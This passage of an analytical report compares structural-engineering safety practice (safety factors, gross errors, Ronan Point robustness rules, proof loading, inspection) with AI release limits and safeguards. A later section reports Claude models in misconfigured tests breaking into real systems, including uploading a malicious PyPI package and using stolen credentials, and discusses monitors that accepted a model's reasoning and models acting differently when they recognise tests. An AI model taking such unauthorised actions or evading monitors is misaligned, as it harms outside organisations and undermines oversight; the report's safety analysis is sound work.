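where the error is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the step. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.1, each miss raises λ by 0.095 and each success lowers it by 0.005. The setting is in balance when one request in twenty gets through. As long as the strictest setting blocks everything, the average miss rate over T requests can't exceed the target by more than (1 + γ)/(γT), however the requests change. To guarantee at most one percentage point above the target takes 1,100 requests.

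That guarantee covers even people who study the filter in order to beat it. But it requires someone to determine quickly and correctly whether each request got through and was dangerous. The method also learns only from its misses. An average miss rate of 5% is useful when a miss means a rude answer, but of little use when a single miss could cause an epidemic.

Versions of the method designed for gradually changing data give recent cases more weight, and their guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much the old and new distributions differ. Without knowing that difference, we can't tell how much of the guarantee remains.

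Both the weighted and the adaptive methods fail when a change in the link between the indicator and harm goes unnoticed. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful requests that get through, the adaptive rule settles at a recorded miss rate of 5% and a true rate of 10%. If a new kind of attack looks harmless to them, the rule records a string of successes and makes the filter less strict. Weighting fails when the variable used to set the weights doesn't reflect the change. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, so a method that weighted past models by their loss would have treated the two alike. An adaptive method would have corrected the limit only after someone had measured what o1 could do.

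## What protects against hazards that no data cover?

A safety factor calibrated on past loads and strengths doesn't account for a mistake in the drawings or a danger that nobody thought of. Structural codes therefore add protections that don't depend on calculating a probability. Designers make buildings that can survive the loss of a part, other engineers check the design, and owners watch for cracks. In 2026, several Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that should have kept them offline, which raised the question of what the equivalent protections for AI would be.

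### Where structural failures come from

In the 1970s, Matousek and Schneider studied 800 cases of damage to structures. *Design of Safe Timber Structures* (Frühwald, Serrano et al., 2007) reports that 37% of the errors arose in planning and design and 35% in construction. In 68% of 723 cases, the people responsible had ignored, misjudged or underestimated the influence that started the damage. Another investigator, Walker, concluded that larger safety factors could have prevented 10% of the failures. None of the failures came from an unusually bad combination of loads.

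Later surveys had similar results. *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases* (Terwel, Boot and Nelisse) attributes about 90% of failures to human error, based on 741 Dutch cases from a newspaper, a confidential reporting scheme and arbitration awards. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) gives a range of 60% to 90% across many studies. *Analysis of structural failures in timber structures* (Frühwald) traces about half of 127 timber failures to the designer and only about 11% to the quality and production of the wood. *Structural failure in large-span timber structures* (2018), which covers 230 cases, finds that heavy snow sometimes triggered a collapse but was rarely its cause.

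In a typical case from 2003, four roof trusses in a Finnish exhibition hall fell two weeks after the hall opened, while carrying a quarter of the snow load they were designed for. Only 7 of 33 steel dowels were in place in the joint where the failure began.

These surveys have a reporting bias, because the people involved often want to hide what went wrong. Terwel and colleagues cite an estimate of 20,000 building mistakes a year in the Netherlands, so 741 cases over two decades are a tiny and unrepresentative sample. Walker's 10% is low partly because existing safety factors already prevent most failures of that kind, so it isn't evidence that the factors could be smaller.

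### Extra strength or better checking?

Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, defines a gross error as a major mistake in planning, design, construction or use that could cause failure. Such an error replaces the expected distribution with a different one, so engineers can't treat it as an unlucky value from the tail. In one example, the steel's strength averages 380 units and the load averages 230. The reliability index, β, is 3.02, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 780. If the builder mistakenly uses a weaker grade with an average strength of 280, the chance rises to about 1 in 6.

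The table extends this example by comparing 10% more strength with a check that catches nine errors in ten, assuming that an error occurs in one structure in a hundred. The last column replaces the wrong grade of steel with an error that leaves only a fifth of the intended strength, as missing dowels might.

| Protection | Chance of failure, wrong grade of steel | Chance of failure, four-fifths of strength missing |
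|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 350 | 1 in 89 |
| 10% more strength | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 99 |
| A check that catches 90% of errors | 1 in 700 | 1 in 440 |

Extra strength protects better than checking does against the milder error, the wrong grade of steel, but does almost nothing against the severe one, missing dowels. Ren and colleagues quote an engineer who called safety factors "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error". That is true of the missing dowels but overstated for the wrong steel.

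In another example, Thoft-Christensen calculates the strength that minimises the total cost of building and failure. If gross errors affect fewer than 2% of structures, the best strength hardly changes. If they affect 5%, ignoring them when choosing the strength raises the total cost by at most 15%. Thoft-Christensen concludes that relatively more spending should go to control, inspection and checking.

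### Robustness rules after Ronan Point

On 16 May 1968, gas exploded on the 18th floor of Ronan Point, a 22-storey block of flats in London that was barely two months old. The blast was relatively minor, according to London Museum's *Built to fail*, but a corner of the tower collapsed and five people died. *Ronan Point Apartment Tower Collapse and its Effect on Building Codes* explains that the tower collapsed because it was built of concrete panels without a frame, and its joints relied largely on friction. The building system was meant for six storeys. Once one wall panel was gone, the load above it had no other path to the ground.

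The Concrete Centre's *Ronan Point remembered* recounts that the inquiry mainly blamed the design and the standards behind it. The wind code dated from 1952, when Britain had few tall buildings, and did not account for the stronger wind at height. A designer could therefore have followed the code and still produced an unsafe tower.

Britain then changed its building regulations to prevent collapses out of proportion to their cause, and many other countries adopted similar robustness rules. Designers tie walls and floors together, or show that the building would stand without any one of its supports. Vrouwenvelder explains that these rules target the step from local damage to total collapse, whatever caused the damage. The chance of collapse is

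P(hazard) × P(local damage, given the hazard) × P(collapse, given local damage)

If ties reduce the last term from 50% to 5%, they cut the chance of collapse tenfold, whether the hazard is a gas explosion, a lorry impact or something nobody has imagined. The designer doesn't need to know the first two terms. But the protection depends on the type of building, and code writers later applied ties meant for panel buildings to other structures without adjusting for their different behaviour.

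### Proof loading

Engineers sometimes load a finished structure on purpose, beyond what it would normally carry. If it survives a proof load q, its strength R must be above q, which cuts off the lower tail of the strength distribution. The chance that a survivor later fails under a load E is

P(failure) = ∫ f(r) × P(E > r) dr / P(R > q), integrated over strengths r above q

where f is the original distribution of strength. In the example from the start of the report, strength averaged 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and load averaged 20 with a standard deviation of 4.

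| Proof load | Structures that break in the test | Chance that a survivor fails later |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 in 370 |
| 24 | 1 in 215 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 30 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 36 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1.9 million |

The last column still assumes that strength follows a normal curve. A weaker guarantee holds for any distribution of strength, because a structure that survived a proof load of 30 units can fail only under a load above 30, which has a chance of about 1 in 160. The test can also catch errors that nobody suspected. If a mistake had halved both the average strength and its scatter, the structure would have an 84% chance of breaking under the proof load.

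Vrouwenvelder calls the proof load the ultimate test but advises engineers to consider carefully what remains uncertain. The test gives no information about future loads. It may also damage the structure, and corrosion may weaken the structure later.

### Checking the design and acting on warnings

JCSS requires measures to prevent gross errors, such as supervision of design and construction, and sets a target probability that applies only if those measures are in place. Interpreting a failure probability therefore requires knowing who checked the work.

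Checkers need to be somewhat independent of the people they check. In 2011, part of the roof of the FC Twente football stadium in the Netherlands collapsed during construction, killing two people. The same companies had successfully completed an earlier extension, and Terwel and colleagues report that unjustified trust between the companies led to too little coordination and control.

Structures often show physical signs of trouble, such as cracks, before the full damage occurs. People could have seen such signs in at least 168 of the 401 newspaper cases. After large cracks appeared in a concrete deck at the Bos en Lommer plaza, a Dutch shopping and housing complex, people evacuated the buildings around it. Nobody was hurt, and investigators then found serious flaws. At an apartment building in Maastricht, builders noticed cracks under a column and added a steel support, but did not investigate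 further. Five balconies collapsed in 2003, killing two people.

Most cracks are harmless, so a warning is useful only if someone has decided what to do about it. Vrouwenvelder recommends working out before an inspection which result would change the decision, and how likely that result is. Inspecting only a sample can also easily miss large, critical flaws, because they are rare. Thoft-Christensen cites a study of tubes in nuclear steam generators in which inspecting half the tubes reduced the risk of a rupture little more than inspecting one in eight, but inspecting all of them was very effective.

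### Can a safety factor cover what has no probability?

Some philosophers of engineering think these measures show that safety is more than a low calculated risk. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) distinguishes risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Safety factors are meant to cover higher loads than expected, worse materials, imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Data can describe the first two, at least away from the tails. The other three are errors in the theory or in its use, and Hansson doubts that a calculation can correct for the possibility that it is wrong. Because these dangers matter as much as the calculable ones, designers should keep safety factors and extra barriers even where they are unnecessary according to the calculation.

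Hansson imagines a ship calculated to be so safe that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. A good engineer would install them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, apply the same distinction between calculated risk and uncertainty about the calculation to 24 principles of safety engineering, from inherently safe design to procedural safeguards.

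Defenders of probabilistic design hold that any danger can be given a probability. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about anything, including an error in the calculation. Vrouwenvelder argues that this approach should in principle cover every uncertainty and lets engineers combine them consistently. Suppose the calculated chance of the ship sinking is 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong and the real figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then eleven times the calculated one, and the cost per life saved by lifeboats falls from $1 billion to about $91 million. The probabilist can compare that cost with the cost of other ways of saving lives, which an unexplained factor doesn't allow.

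Unexplained safety factors can also hide risk. Thoft-Christensen observes that high safety factors, together with a lack of information about how structures really behave, lead some engineers and members of the public to believe in absolute safety. Thorburn and MacArthur similarly complain that partial factors distract from gross error, which they consider the greater danger to the public.

Ronan Point, a new form of building, is a good test of both positions. An extra barrier would have saved the tower, but a larger safety factor on panel strength probably wouldn't have, because the weakness was in the joints and the missing load path. Gas explosions were familiar, so the designers could have estimated their probability. If each flat had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious explosion each year (an assumed figure), a tower of a hundred flats would have a 6% chance over sixty years. But a probabilistic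 method doesn't help with a hazard that nobody includes in it.

New materials can also weaken over time. In the winter of 2005–06, an ice rink roof in Bad Reichenhall, Germany, collapsed and killed a number of people. Frühwald and colleagues say one significant reason was that the glue in its timber girders was not durable enough in humid air, and the roof had often leaked. A larger factor on initial strength would have delayed the collapse as the glue decayed, but only inspection could have caught the decay before the roof fell. A larger factor does help when a theory is moderately wrong. *Structural design failures*, from the Institution of Engineers in Scotland, describes a steel box girder bridge at Cleddau in Wales that collapsed during construction in 1970 because a plate buckled in a way that the design analysis could not predict. If the analysis had overstated the strength by 30%,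 a spare factor of 1.5 would have been enough.

Hansson's argument therefore supports extra barriers better than it supports larger factors. It also doesn't determine how large a factor should be, since a danger without a probability could justify a factor of two or of ten. Probabilists can calculate a size, but only from inputs such as the 1% above, which nobody can check. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) regard the two approaches as complementary, with probabilities most useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures. That seems right, provided designers choose cheap, general protections for the dangers they can't list.

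### Claude models on the open internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The company later found a fourth incident, from January. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target computer. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but the test environment, which the same outside partner had built for all four tests, was misconfigured and connected it to the internet.

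Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An unreleased research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems.

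Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but in September it called the behaviour misaligned. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. Better isolation would have prevented these incidents without changing the model. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate case in which British government testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it again took unauthorised actions.

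This was a gross error in Thoft-Christensen's sense. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as these four, which took up seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million. But when researchers recreated the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Such a misconfiguration is rare, like a builder using the wrong steel, and that is the main reason the overall rate is so low.

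No safety factor on a capability score would have covered this. Opus 4.6 later scored about 12 hours on METR's tasks, within the illustrative limit of 19 hours derived earlier. A release limit also doesn't apply during pre-release tests, when all four incidents happened. Anthropic's audits didn't reveal the hazard either, because Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

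### How well the protections carry over to AI

For AI systems, the counterpart of a second load path is a set of independent safeguards. In these tests, the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard, so there was little other protection when the isolation proved faulty. Anthropic later found that the filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the reasoning that nothing was real. Unlike a steel tie, which works without any information from the failing wall, this kind of monitor depends on the model's own account.

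Outside review corresponds to independent checking in structural engineering. Anthropic found the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR, which is investigating all four with wide access to records and staff. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant set, so preparing for the review exposed an error before the review began. The analogy is weak because a building checker has a detailed code to work from, whereas most AI standards predate general-purpose models, so the reviewer must judge the standard as well as the work.

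Staged release resembles proof loading. A developer gives a model to a small group, watches what happens, and then widens access. But a beam that has carried 30 units can also carry 29, whereas a model that refuses the most dangerous requests may still comply with a milder-looking one. Unlike a beam, a model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulated environment, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the result doesn't show what they would do in a real one. Staged release avoids some of this problem because it involves real users, but the vetted people who get early access are the least likely to attempt serious misuse.

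Incident reporting in structural engineering has a closer match in AI. The Dutch confidential scheme collected 189 reports, mostly from building inspectors and structural engineers, and 84% of them involved no damage because someone had caught the mistake in time. AI developers could report near misses in the same way. A report can still spread a mistaken explanation. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the break-ins to a malfunction caused by misconfiguration, which was close to Anthropic's own account before the company revised it. Reporting schemes also need lasting support. An American archive of building failures closed after some years for lack of funding.

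The last protection is the ability to shut the system down. An owner can close a cracked building, and a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but the developer can't take back copies of the weights that other people have downloaded or stolen. Monitoring can still reveal a danger in a model with open weights, but the developer can no longer respond by withdrawing the model. It therefore has to find the serious errors before release, when it has the least experience of how people use the model.

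### What larger margins cost

Since errors cause most failures, requiring every structure to be stronger would be expensive and bring little benefit. Terwel and colleagues estimate that a Dutch resident's yearly chance of dying in a structural failure at home is about 1 in 90 million, far below the limit of 1 in 100,000 used for existing buildings. They attribute this to hidden reserves of strength and visible warnings. With the risk already this low, extra material could save very few residents. TUM's *Structural design code of the 21th century* describes research that instead looks for safety hidden in conservative design formulas, so that codes can balance it against the use of material.

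For AI, the main drawback is delay. The next table uses the earlier illustrative limit on time horizons, with a dangerous level of 160 hours and horizons that double every 3.6 months. It adds an assumed 1 in 200 chance that a gross error, such as a misconfigured test, lets a dangerous model pass, whatever the limit.

| Calibrated chance of false clearance | Highest permitted measurement | Chance including gross error | Restriction starts earlier by |
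|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 32 hours | 1 in 67 | |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19 hours | 1 in 170 | 2.7 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12 hours | 1 in 200 | Another 2.3 months |

The first tightening reduces the total chance of false clearance by a factor of 2.5. The second adds nearly as much delay for users but reduces that chance by only 15%. A developer that then advertised a 1 in 10,000 chance would understate it by a factor of about fifty, and the precision of the figure would make the error harder to suspect.

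People also change their behavior in response to safety margins. Hansson cites evidence that drivers with better brakes went faster or braked later. A very strict limit likewise gives a developer more reason to game its scores or keep a strong model for internal use. Users who lose access to a useful model may turn to a less careful supplier.

Better control of errors has drawbacks too, but it doesn't restrict safe models. In the example, halving the chance of a gross error to 1 in 400 while keeping the 19-hour limit would bring the total chance to about 1 in 290. Lowering the limit to 12 hours would reduce the total chance by less and add 2.3 months of restriction.
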